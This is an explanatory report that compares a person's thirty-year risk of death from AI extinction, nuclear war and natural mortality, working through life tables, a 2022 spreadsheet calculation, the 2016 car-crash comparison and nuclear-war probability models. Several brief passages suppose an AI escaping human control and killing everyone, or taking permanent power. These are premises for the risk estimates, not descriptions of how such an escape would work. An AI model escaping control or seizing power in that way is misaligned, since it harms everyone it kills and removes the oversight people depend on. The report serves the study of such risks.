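# Expected life-years lost to AI extinction, nuclear war and natural mortality over thirty years

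## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

This report compares AI extinction, nuclear war and natural mortality as threats to one person's life over thirty years. Natural mortality here covers heart disease, cancer, road accidents and every other cause of death that statisticians already count. AI extinction means that an artificial intelligence escapes human control and kills everyone. Death statistics make no allowance for this or for nuclear war, and writers usually discuss both for their effects on humanity or later generations rather than on one person. The comparison goes back to a pseudonymous 2022 calculation for a 23-year-old man in the United Kingdom.

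*Natural mortality* means death from all the causes in today's life tables, including accidents and suicide. It does not mean asteroids or volcanoes, which some authors call natural risks. The *horizon* is the thirty-year period over which deaths count.

### Probability over one year and over thirty

A *life table* gives, for each age, the probability of dying within the year and the average number of years left to live, called the *remaining life expectancy*. A probability of 0.004 at age 50 means that of 1,000 people who turn 50, four die before turning 51. If three people aged 80 live another 2, 9 and 13 years, their remaining life expectancy at 80 was 8 years. In a life table, this average is calculated from a stated set of death rates, usually current ones, so it is not a forecast of medical progress.

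A risk of 1% a year comes to 26% over thirty years, not the 30% that adding the annual risks would give, because each year's 1% applies only to the people still alive. Of 1,000 people, on average 10 die in the first year and 9.9 in the second, and about 740 are left after thirty years. An annual probability p gives a cumulative probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years. The correction hardly matters for small risks, since 0.1% a year gives 2.96% rather than 3%. It matters much more at 5% a year, where the cumulative risk is 79% but addition gives an impossible 150%.

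A probability is useless without the period it covers, and even specialists can reason badly about periods. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) criticizes calculations of the value of reducing such risks. The first error he identifies is focusing on cumulative risk instead of risk per period.

The *hazard* is the rate of dying from a cause at a given moment among those still alive. It is close to the annual probability of death when it is small, but the gap widens as it grows. A hazard of 0.01 per year gives an annual probability of 0.995%, and a hazard of 0.5 per year gives 39%. The hazard in a life table rises steeply through adult life, while the hazard from AI may be close to zero now and far higher in the year when somebody builds a sufficiently capable system.

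That system is usually called *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Definitions differ between forecasts. The scenario that *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) links most directly to extinction involves something stronger, an AGI with autonomy and a superhuman ability to plan. The definition matters because many forecasts have two parts. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within thirty years, and a 5% chance of killing everyone within that time if it arrives, the risk is 3%. A forecaster with a looser definition of AGI should give a higher first number and probably a lower second one, so it is risky to combine numbers from different forecasters.

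Causes of death are *competing risks* because each one removes people whom another might have killed later. If natural mortality alone would kill 5% of a group over thirty years and a catastrophe alone would kill 10%, together they would kill 14.5% rather than 15%, provided the two are independent.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

*Extinction* is the death of every human. *Existential catastrophe* is broader in the definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers either the premature end of intelligent life from Earth or a future in which that life survives but permanently loses most of its potential. The second kind could happen without any deaths.

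Mass death has no agreed threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed defining a global catastrophe as one that causes ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes reports on such dangers, sets the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population. Estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh suggest that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which meets the first definition but not the second.

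| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Half die and the survivors rebuild | No | No | 0.5 |
| Half die and the survivors never recover | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| AI takes permanent control and spares everyone | No | Yes | 0 |
| The influenza of 1918 | No | No | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The literature does not consistently distinguish "existential risk" from "extinction risk". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a report for the research organisation RAND, use "existential risk" to mean human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats the two terms as interchangeable in his review because he covers only existential risks that bear on extinction. That is reasonable within one paper, but it causes trouble when somebody takes a number from one text and uses it in another.

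One person's chance of dying depends on the *casualty fraction* in the last column of the table, which is the share of a stated population that dies if the catastrophe happens. Multiplying the annual probability of the catastrophe by its casualty fraction gives the *personal annual risk*. A 1% annual chance of a war that kills half of humanity exposes the average person to a risk of 0.5% a year, the same as a 0.5% annual chance of extinction. So at equal probability, such a war endangers an individual half as much as extinction does. Someone who cares about all future generations will see a much larger difference between the two, but personal annual risk covers only the danger to one living person.

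ÓhÉigeartaigh reports simulations of nuclear war in which billions of people die, mostly of famine, but still thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Anyone who ranks threats by their chance of causing human extinction will therefore put nuclear war well down the list, however likely it is to kill a given person.

The definition includes the words "a stated population" because the same expected toll can mean very different risks for different people. The risk-communication consultant Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, describes two hypothetical hazards. One kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. The other has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some time in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, and Sandman wants to explain why the second upsets people so much more. But the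 personal risks differ too. In a country of 250 million, each person's annual risk from the first hazard is one in five million, while the annual risk from the second is about one in a hundred for someone who lives in the threatened neighbourhood. A worldwide casualty fraction may likewise be a poor guide to the risk for a person who lives near a likely target.

### The car-crash comparison of 2016

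Comparisons between catastrophe and everyday death have gone wrong before. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) for the Global Challenges Foundation, claimed that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die through extinction as on the road. It put an American's chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 0.011%, which is roughly 1 in 120 over a lifetime. For extinction it used 0.1% a year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. The ratio of the annual risks is about nine, so "more than five times" was conservative given those inputs.

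The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change, led by the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern needed a rate at which to discount the welfare of future people. He refused to count their welfare for less just because it comes later, and discounted it only for the possibility that no future people would exist. His model needed a number for that possibility, so he assumed 0.1% a year rather than estimating it from studies of asteroids, wars or pandemics.

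Sandman traces how the 0.1% figure came to be treated as a finding. In the body of their report, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" the figure, which was defensible, if misleading. A full-page pull-quote then called it "this estimate". Robinson Meyer based an article in *The Atlantic*, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, on the pull-quote, and his original text said the Stern Review had "estimated" a 0.1% yearly risk. A critic on Tumblr challenged this chain of claims. The Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published an erratum that accepted the criticism and linked to it.

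*The Atlantic* corrected its article with a note at the top that the number was a modelling assumption, but the note gave it as ".01", which is ten times too high. The correction did not spread widely. Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, a reprint of the article, still had the old text in February 2026. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, a piece for *Fortune*, wrote that the Stern Review's authors "believe" in the 0.1%, converted 1 in 120 to 1.2% instead of 0.8%, and called the figure for a whole century "annualized"; a copy of the page from 2026 carries no correction. In July 2016, well after the erratum, an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies repeated the comparison, though its author wrote that the Stern Review had "stipulated" the probability.

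Sandman is forgiving about all this. In his view, the report's main point was that people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and should do the same for unlikely catastrophes, which doesn't require a precise number. He is right about precaution, but a claim that one risk is five times another does require one. The two risks are equal when the annual probability of extinction is 0.011%, rather than the report's 0.1%, and below that their order reverses. This is the *break-even value*, the value of an input at which two risks are equal.

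The risk of extinction from threats unrelated to human activity is almost certainly lower than an American's risk of dying on the road, which is about 0.01% a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, of less than one chance in 870,000 a year, or about a ninetieth of the road risk. He adds a caution from Seth Baum that the record does not reflect how fragile modern civilisation may be. Even so, the 2016 claim could hold only if extinction through human activity (war, engineered disease, AI) is likelier than 0.01% a year, and there is no long survival record for those threats. The claim may well be true, but the Stern Review contains no evidence for or against it.

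A second confusion was over which events the claim covered. The report dealt with events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, while the 0.1% referred to human extinction. Meyer noticed this and concluded that the figure probably understated the danger of dying in a global cataclysm. Including smaller catastrophes does raise the risk, but each must be weighted by the share of people it kills. An event that kills exactly a tenth of humanity, with a probability of 0.5% a year, adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average person's annual risk of death.

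### One in six

The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh made a bolder comparison in a book of 2021. The blurb of the paperback, Leigh (2024), *What’s the Worst That Could Happen?*, puts the odds that a typical US resident will die in a catastrophe at 1 in 6, fifteen times the odds of a fatal car crash. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What’s the worst that could happen?*, a notice of the book, sets out the reasoning: if humanity has a one in six chance of being wiped out this century, then the typical Australian is fifteen times likelier to die that way than on the road. (The multiple can be right for both nationalities only if American and Australian roads are equally deadly.)

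Writing for the Lowy Institute, Leigh credited the one-in-six figure to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and described it as the chance of a "species-ending event". But Ord's figure, in *The Precipice* (2020), is for existential catastrophe over the next century, as a ScienceAlert article on the number correctly reports. In a May 2026 lecture, published on the ministers' website as the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Leigh again gave one in six as the odds of extinction, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act". He did allow that a catastrophe that permanently rules out recovery might belong in the same category. That may be reasonable for an economist valuing the whole future, but not for estimating a person's odds of dying, because people alive at the time may survive such a catastrophe.

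Ord's figure of one in six is an inaccurate measure of personal risk because it includes futures in which humanity loses its prospects but people go on living, which inflates it, and leaves out disasters that kill enormous numbers of people but from which the survivors recover. The 
omission is large, since Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe through nuclear war, only about 1 in 1,000 for the century, excludes every nuclear war after which civilisation recovers. Without a separate estimate for each of these groups, nobody can tell whether one in six is too high or too low as a chance of dying.

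The period is also wrong, because the one-in-six risk is over a hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 0.18% a year, or 13.6% over an eighty-year lifetime and 5.3% over thirty years. Using the lifetime figure reduces the multiple from fifteen to about twelve.

### What the calculation needs

For each threat, the calculation needs a probability over a stated period and the share of people who would die. Ord's figure lacks the share who would die, and the 2016 comparison had only an assumed probability. Both comparisons also counted every death equally. For a young person, this hides a considerable difference in timing, since most natural deaths within the next thirty years would come late in the period, while a war could come in any year.

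The third quantity is the number of years lost with each death. Suppose a man of 23 can expect to live 57 more years. He would lose nearly all of them if a catastrophe killed him next year, and perhaps 30 if he died of a heart attack at 52. If he faced a 3% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second, he would be more likely to die of the heart attack, but his expected loss from the catastrophe would be larger, at about 1.7 years compared with 1.5.

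## The chance of dying within thirty years

Because a person dies only once, the chance of dying from one cause depends on all the others. The calculation goes year by year. For each year, take the chance that the person is still alive when the year begins, and multiply it by the probability that somebody alive at that point dies from the cause during the year. The sum of these products is the chance of dying from that cause over the whole period:

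Pₖ(T) = S(1) × qₖ(1) + S(2) × qₖ(2) + … + S(T) × qₖ(T)

Here k is the cause of death and T is the number of years. S(t) is the chance of being alive at the start of year t, and qₖ(t) is the probability that someone alive at that point dies from k during the year. The person is alive now, so S(1) is 1. Each later S is the previous one multiplied by the chance of surviving all causes, not only k, during the year in between.

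Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the twentieth year from now. At the death rates in the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2021 to 2023, 98% of men now aged 23 would still be alive when that year began, so the catastrophe adds 0.98 percentage points to their risk. It adds only 0.51 points for men now aged 65, because 49% of them would already have died of other causes.

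A life table provides a shortcut for calculating the chance of dying from all causes combined. It starts with 100,000 newborns and lists how many survive to each age, so dividing the survivors at a later age by those at an earlier one gives the chance of living from one to the other. In an example from the official figures in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), 43,776 of the 98,950 people alive at 20 reach 85, which is 44.2%. The chance of dying between those ages is therefore 55.8%.

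### The calculation of 2022

The 23-year-old man in the 2022 calculation wrote it himself, under the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist. He wanted to show that AI endangers people alive today, so that nobody needs to care about distant generations to take the danger seriously. He compared the chance that AI would kill him by 2052 with his chance of dying from all ordinary causes by then.

He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a spreadsheet by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He based the danger on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, from which he took a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives. (Carlsmith was mainly concerned with humanity losing power to AI, so using his figure as a chance of death assumes that everyone then dies.) He used the UK's actuarial tables for deaths from ordinary causes.

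He multiplied Cotra's probability for each year by 7.9% and kept a running total, which reached 3.7% in 2052. For natural mortality, he multiplied each year's probability of death by the chance of surviving until then, and that total reached 5.3%. Dividing 3.7 by the sum of the two totals gives his headline result, a 41% chance that AI would be the cause if he died within thirty years.

He multiplied every year's probability of AGI by the same 7.9% chance that it would be fatal. The headline figure of 3.7% therefore implies about a 47% chance that AGI arrives within the thirty years to 2052 (3.7 divided by 7.9). Readers who disagree with either the 7.9% or the 47% can substitute their own number and redo the multiplication.

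On his own figures, he had about a 9% chance of dying within the thirty years, so the 41% should not be read as a chance of dying. Natural mortality as a whole was still a larger danger than AI. He called AI by far his most likely cause of death because he compared it with single causes. He put any one cause at no more than a quarter of all deaths, or at most 1.3% over the thirty years, well under the 3.7% for AI. But this depends on how finely the causes are divided. "Cancer of the pancreas" would never account for a quarter of deaths among young men, but "accidents and suicide" as a single heading could easily exceed that share.

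He thought that both AI inputs were too low. His own guess was a 25% risk given AGI, with an even chance of AGI by 2040. That makes 12.5% by 2040, more than twice his chance of dying of natural causes by 2052. He used the published estimates to show that the conclusion follows from views already common among effective altruists, his intended readers. He also suspected that the risk is higher if AGI comes early, because there would be less time to make it safe. The calculation applies the same 7.9% whatever year AGI arrives. If he is right, the 3.7% is too low even for someone who accepts 7.9% as the average over all dates.

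But he warned that almost everyone who had seriously estimated these quantities was already inclined to worry about AI, so the numbers could be far too high. After a reader's rough figures put nuclear war slightly above natural mortality, he conceded that treating other catastrophes as negligible had been a mistake.

### Deaths counted twice

One critic found an arithmetic error. The natural column accounts for the chance that the man has already died, but the AI column doesn't, so the AI total counts him as killed by AI in 2045 even if he died in a road accident in 2040. The critic corrected the spreadsheet and reported that the ratio of AI deaths to natural deaths fell slightly. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that he had copied the yearly probabilities without adjusting them, and that with numbers this small it made little difference.

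He was right about the size of the error, and a full correction changes the result even less than the critic's did. If the 3.7% risk from AI is spread evenly over the thirty years, allowing for earlier natural deaths at the rates in the current UK table lowers it to 3.64%, and AI's share of early deaths drops from 41.1% to 40.7%. But the natural column needs the same correction, as another reader suspected, because a man killed by AI in 2040 cannot die of a heart attack in 2045. That column falls from 5.3% to 5.17%, which brings AI's share to 41.3%, slightly above the original 41.1%. The natural figure falls more because most natural deaths come late in the period, after much of the AI risk has passed.

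The error is harmless only because the man is young. For a British man of 65, the same evenly spread 3.7% risk falls to about 2.3% after accounting for the chance that he dies of something else first. The 2022 spreadsheet therefore needs this correction before it is adapted for an older person.

### Why the horizon matters so much

The same critic's more serious objection was that the statistic should not motivate anybody. Dying young is unlikely, and people who do are more likely to be killed by a bus than by Alzheimer's disease, but that is no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, AI's large share of early deaths is a poor guide to how much a person should fear it over a whole life.

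AISafetyIsNotLongtermist acknowledged in his caveats that natural mortality approaches 100% over a long enough period, while the risk from AI can never exceed the 7.9% he assumed. The effect is easiest to see with a risk that stays the same at every age. A risk of 0.126% a year comes to 3.7% over thirty years, the same total as in his AI column. The next table compares this constant risk with natural mortality for a British man aged 23, using 2021 to 2023 rates and treating each risk as if it acted alone.

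| Years from now | Natural mortality | Constant risk of 0.126% a year | Constant risk as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 54% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 3.7% | 42% |
| 40 | 11.5% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 25.1% | 6.1% | 20% |

The same two dangers change places between the twentieth and thirtieth years. (The risk from AI is not really constant. Forecasts that put little of it in the next few years would give AI a smaller share in the top row.)

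The problem comes from the thirty-year cut-off rather than from conditioning on an early death. The ratio of 41% to 59% is the same as that of 3.7% to 5.3%, so removing the condition from the headline would give AI the same weight relative to other causes. The objection also doesn't affect the 3.7% itself. Someone who accepts the inputs should still believe that AI has about a one in 27 chance of killing him by 2052, whatever else might kill him later.

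The statistic suits somebody who cares only about whether he reaches 2052, because it counts a death in 2024 and a death in 2051 equally. The critic added that it would suit a person who valued every year until 2052 equally and placed no value on life after that, but such a person would mind dying in 2024 far more than dying in 2051.

In reply, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist agreed that self-interest is a poor reason to work on AI safety, since one person can hardly change the risk. He still defended the focus on early death, arguing that a man who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, while a man of 23 who avoids being hit by a bus probably has sixty good years left. This is a sound reason to give more weight to causes that kill the young, but he had not calculated the life-years lost, and the probability of dying by 2052 is not a substitute. For a 23-year-old, that probability counts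 a death at 24 the same as a death at 52 and leaves out a death at 54.

### Natural mortality at 23, 45 and 65

Estimates of natural mortality rest on much better data than estimates for AI extinction or nuclear war. The table below gives the chance of dying within thirty years, calculated from the numbers of survivors in the official British life table for 2021 to 2023 and the American life tables for 2024.

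| | Age 23 | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK men | 5.2% | 27.2% | 92.6% |
| UK women | 3.0% | 18.7% | 86.3% |
| US men | 8.0% | 31.5% | 91.4% |
| US women | 4.3% | 21.4% | 85.1% |

The first entry is very close to the 5.3% of 2022. A slightly newer British table, for 2022 to 2024, would probably lower the figures a little. ONS's *National life tables* (2025) puts male life expectancy at birth at 79.1 years for that period, up from 78.8 for 2021 to 2023. The older period includes two of the three years in which the pandemic raised British mortality.

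At 23, natural mortality depends a good deal on sex and country. A British woman of that age has a natural mortality of 3.0% over thirty years, so if the 3.7% for AI were right, AI would be more likely to kill her than all the causes of death covered by the life table combined. For an American man, AI would be less than half as likely to kill him as those causes. The national differences shrink with age, and by 65 the American figures are slightly lower than the British ones.

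The thirty-year risk of natural death rises steeply with age because the annual probability of death grows roughly exponentially through adult life, a pattern called Gompertz's law after the actuary who described it in 1825. Among British men, the annual probability is 0.058% at 23, 0.25% at 45, 1.25% at 65 and 9.6% at 85. It doubles about every eight years between 35 and 85. Over thirty years, a 65-year-old therefore faces high annual rates that a 23-year-old would reach only after the period ends.

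The risk of dying also grows within the thirty years. Of the British men who die between 23 and 53, 14% die in the first ten years and 59% in the last ten. Their average age at death is about 43. This is why natural mortality looks so much larger over a long horizon than over a short one.

American figures also change noticeably from year to year. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, gives a man of 23 a thirty-year risk of 8.8%, compared with 8.0% in the table for 2024. The two agencies cover slightly different populations, so a change in mortality does not explain all of the difference. But Arias and colleagues found that male life expectancy at birth rose by 0.7 years between 2023 and 2024. For both sexes combined, the fall in deaths from unintentional injuries, which include most drug overdoses, contributed most to the improvement.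 Such deaths make up a large part of the risk for young men.

No figure of the same quality is available for the whole world. *Estimate your age of death*, an online calculator that uses an international mortality database, explains that only wealthy countries report deaths in this much detail. Any worldwide life table must therefore use modelling for much of humanity. Young adults in poorer countries generally die at higher rates than those in Britain, so the true baseline for most 23-year-olds is probably higher than the British one.

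The chance of dying within thirty years varies widely even within a single rich country. At 2024 rates, 8.9% of all American men die between the ages of 25 and 55, but the figure is 3.7% for Asian men and 23.9% for American Indian and Alaska Native men. Human extinction would kill all of them equally, so the 3.7% risk from AI in the 2022 calculation would equal the natural mortality of Asian men but be less than a sixth of that of American Indian and Alaska Native men.

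### Tables for one year and tables for a lifetime

All the figures so far come from *period* tables. A period table takes the death rates of one year, or a few years combined, and applies them to an imaginary group of people throughout their lives. It assumes that a man of 23 will face the same death rate when he reaches 53 as men of 53 face today. A *cohort* table follows people born in the same year and uses the rate for each age in the year when they reach it. For a person aged 65 in 2020, ONS explains, the cohort table uses the 2020 rate for age 65, the 2021 rate for age 66, and so on. For anyone still alive, statisticians have to project the rates for future years.

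The choice between period and cohort tables matters because death rates have usually fallen over time. ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) illustrates the difference with imaginary twins, Jack and Chloe, born in 2000. At 26, Jack can expect to live another 54.3 years by the period table and 59.2 by the cohort table. For Chloe, the figures are 58.0 and 62.6. ONS considers the cohort figures more realistic and warns that period tables do not give a true estimate of how long people will live.

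The 2022 calculation used death rates that its author said he expected medicine to lower. ONS assumes that in the long run the probability of death at each age up to 90 will fall by 1.1% a year. Its projection starts from recent trends and converges on that rate over 25 years, but applying 1.1% from the beginning gives a good idea of the effect. A 23-year-old British man's risk of dying within thirty years falls from 5.2% to about 4.2%. At 45 the risk falls from 27% to 22%, and at 65 from 93% to 87%. The 23-year-old's risk would fall to about 3.6% with the 1.9% annual improvement in ONS's high life expectancy projection, and to 4.7% with the 0.5% in its low projection.

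Accounting for this objection therefore raises AI's share of early deaths. If the 2022 figure of 5.3% falls in the same proportion, to about 4.3%, that share goes from 41% to 46%.

This improvement may not continue, though. The UK Government Actuary's Department (GAD) reports that progress slowed markedly from around 2011, as the rapid decline in deaths from heart disease and stroke stalled. Official projections had underestimated improvements for years, then became too optimistic even before the pandemic. The ONS reports that British life expectancy has hardly changed in the last ten years. For a British man of 23, a reasonable estimate of the chance of dying within thirty years is 4% to 5%. Today's death rates imply a figure near the top of that range.

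AISafetyIsNotLongtermist expected a much larger fall if AGI comes close, because it would speed up medical research. The two columns would then depend on each other, because AGI creates the AI risk but, if it arrives and does not kill everyone, could also push natural mortality well below any official projection. The formula can handle this only with a separate set of death rates for the years after AGI, which a simple life table cannot supply. Period tables also leave out any large new disaster. *Estimate your age of death* lists both a global catastrophe and a medical breakthrough as events that would make its results inaccurate.

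### The annual risk that matches natural mortality

Estimates for catastrophes often come as annual probabilities, so it helps to know which constant annual risk would add up to the same thirty-year total as natural mortality. With the 5.3% of 2022, the chance of surviving is 94.7%, and the annual risk p has to satisfy

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.947

The thirtieth root of 0.947 is 0.9982, so the break-even value of p for a British man of 23 is about 0.0018, or 0.18% a year. The 5.2% in the newer British table gives the same value after rounding.

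The 0.18% is a personal annual risk, so a catastrophe that kills half the population would need an annual probability of 0.36% to match it, and one that kills a tenth would need 1.8%.

Other people have very different break-even values:

| | Age 23 | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK men | 0.18% | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| UK women | 0.10% | 0.69% | 6.4% |
| US men | 0.28% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| US women | 0.15% | 0.80% | 6.1% |

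The British man's 0.18% matches the annual equivalent of Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate only by coincidence. The Stern Review assumes a risk of 0.1% a year, which, if true, would roughly match natural mortality for a British woman of 23. At 65, natural mortality far exceeds the risk of any proposed catastrophe expressed as a constant annual rate.

Each entry compares the two risks as if each acted alone. This hardly matters where both are small, but it matters a great deal at 65, because a constant risk of 8% a year would kill many people before natural death rates reached that level. If both risks operated together, the constant risk would cause more of the deaths.

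Even for the man of 23, a constant catastrophe risk of 0.18% a year matches natural mortality only over the full thirty years. His natural mortality stays below 0.18% a year until he is about 41, then rises to more than twice that by his early fifties. After ten years, his cumulative chance of death would be 1.8% from the constant risk and 0.7% from natural mortality. After twenty years, the figures would be 3.6% and 2.1%. A catastrophe at the break-even risk would therefore still tend to kill him younger.

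## How likely a nuclear war is in any one year

For a British man of 23, nuclear war is as dangerous as natural mortality over thirty years if its annual probability multiplied by its casualty fraction is about 0.18%. The probability is hard to estimate because no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some researchers count past wars, some model the steps that could lead to a nuclear war, and others survey specialists or forecasters with good track records. Their estimates range from about 0.02% to more than 2% a year, partly because they disagree about the risk and partly because they define "nuclear war" differently.

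### Counting past wars

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define a nuclear war as one state's attack on another with nuclear weapons. The only one in the 72 years before they wrote was in 1945, which suggests a rate of 1 in 72, or 1.4% a year. They consider this a poor guide. The United States then had the world's only nuclear weapons and no nuclear retaliation to fear, and nuclear weapons cannot be invented during a war again. These differences suggest a rate below 1.4%, but later crises that might have ended in nuclear war suggest a higher one.

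Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed about which past events to count toward the base rate. Many took the rate to be zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than the catastrophes they had to forecast. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

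The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not mean the risk is zero. Some participants used the rule of three to set an upper limit. Under this rule, after n years without an event, a statistician can be 95% confident that its annual rate is below 3/n. For the 81 years since 1945, that limit is 3.7% a year. The record does little to distinguish between rates below it. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44% at an annual risk of 1%, and 92% at a risk of 0.1%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher.

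Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always come up tails. He argues that analysts can learn more from the same history by studying events that went part of the way to war.

### Multiplying the steps from crisis to war

In 2008 Hellman modelled one route to war between the United States and Russia, a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. The annual rate is

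r × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

where r is the yearly number of events that could grow into such a crisis. P₁ is the chance that one of them does, P₂ the chance that somebody then uses a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that full-scale nuclear war follows.

Hellman found three initiating events in fifty years: the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. This makes r 0.06 a year. Only one of the three became a full crisis, so P₁ is 0.33. There are no historical figures for the last two steps, so he let the probability of each range from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the four numbers gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of nuclear war a year. Leaving out the final step gives a 0.2% to 1% chance a year of any use of a nuclear weapon. Scouras (2019) attributes this second range to Hellman in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic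 Risk*.

The historical data in the model amount to one crisis in fifty years, the Cuban missile crisis, and the model's later steps rest on judgement. The model counts three initiating events in those fifty years, of which one in three becomes a crisis, so the number of initiating events cancels out. Baum and colleagues object that three events are a tiny sample, and that with slightly different luck there could have been one or five, but the cancellation makes this matter less than it seems.

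People involved in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how likely it was to lead to war, so their estimates don't narrow the range. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in 100. If such a crisis happens once every fifty years, Kennedy's odds give a 0.7% to 1% chance of war a year, and Bundy's give at most 0.02%.

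Hellman regards his range as a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. But it is a lower bound only if his guesses for the last two steps are not too high. He compares the risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001% annual chance of catastrophic failure.

A false alarm could also start a nuclear war. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated how often American or Russian warning systems produce false alarms, then multiplied that rate by the chance that officers pass an alarm up each level of command and a leader orders a launch. Their median estimate for a war starting this way was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

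The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues treats the rate of nuclear war as the sum of two routes. The first is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, multiplied by the chance that one does. The second is the rate of false beliefs about being under attack, multiplied by the chance that a state "retaliates". Baum and colleagues divide these routes into 14 scenarios and list 60 historical incidents, but they decline to calculate a probability. Doing so would require judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that.

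Graves's *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* estimates the risk from only two crises, Cuba in 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. The 21 years between them plus the following 36 years without a third give an average of 57 years between crises. Graves combined this average with an assumed chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war, and got an 11% probability of nuclear war over forty years, or about 0.29% a year.

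All these models require an estimate of the chance of escalation, and a pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment suggests that specialists agree little on it. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) gave 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters a set of imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from one threshold to the next. The thresholds were, in order, 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state.

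For one of the crises with China, participants' estimates of the chance of the final outcome, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's numbers would imply a war after about eleven seconds, and another's would imply one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Hellman's range of 0.1 to 0.5 is very narrow by comparison. Some participants who gave the smallest estimates probably just meant "never". The estimates are not annual probabilities, because they assume a crisis has already begun. They also varied too much for Kwong and colleagues to tell whether a crisis with one adversary was more dangerous than with another.

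### What the 1.1% is an average of

Luisa Rodriguez combined several kinds of evidence in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019). She estimated a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance per year of one between the United States and Russia.

For the larger figure she drew on the historical frequency and two surveys of experts. In 2005 the office of the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security specialists about a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, and their median was 20% within ten years. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked researchers about nuclear wars of different sizes before 2100. Rodriguez also had unpublished forecasts from 2018 by *superforecasters*, people who had outperformed others in large forecasting tournaments. Four figures in her text give exactly her result:

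| Evidence | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency | Use of nuclear weapons in war | 1.4% |
| Lugar's survey | Any attack with a nuclear explosion | 2.21% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | War that kills at least a million people | 0.39% |
| Superforecasters | Attack by a state that kills at least one person | 0.40% |
| Simple average | | 1.10% |

Each row describes a different event. Lugar's question covered terrorism as well as war, and was asked when fear of nuclear terrorism was intense. Rodriguez treated a war that kills a million people as equivalent to any nuclear war, reasoning that smaller ones are unlikely. The historical frequency and the Lugar survey contribute 82% of the total but are the weakest evidence of the four. Scouras points out that answers to Lugar's question ranged from 0% to 100%, and that only 18 of the 79 respondents chose the most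 common band, 1% to 9%.

The 0.38% is the average of three numbers: 0.9% for false alarms, 0.24% from a 2015 survey by the Project for Study of the 21st Century, and 0.01% from the superforecasters. The false-alarm estimate makes up more than three quarters of the sum, although it leaves out deliberate war. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post fitted a curve to that estimate's 90% interval and got a median of 0.4%, not 0.9%. The survey figure is also uncertain, because Rodriguez found apparent typing errors in the original report and had to decide which numbers and period were intended.

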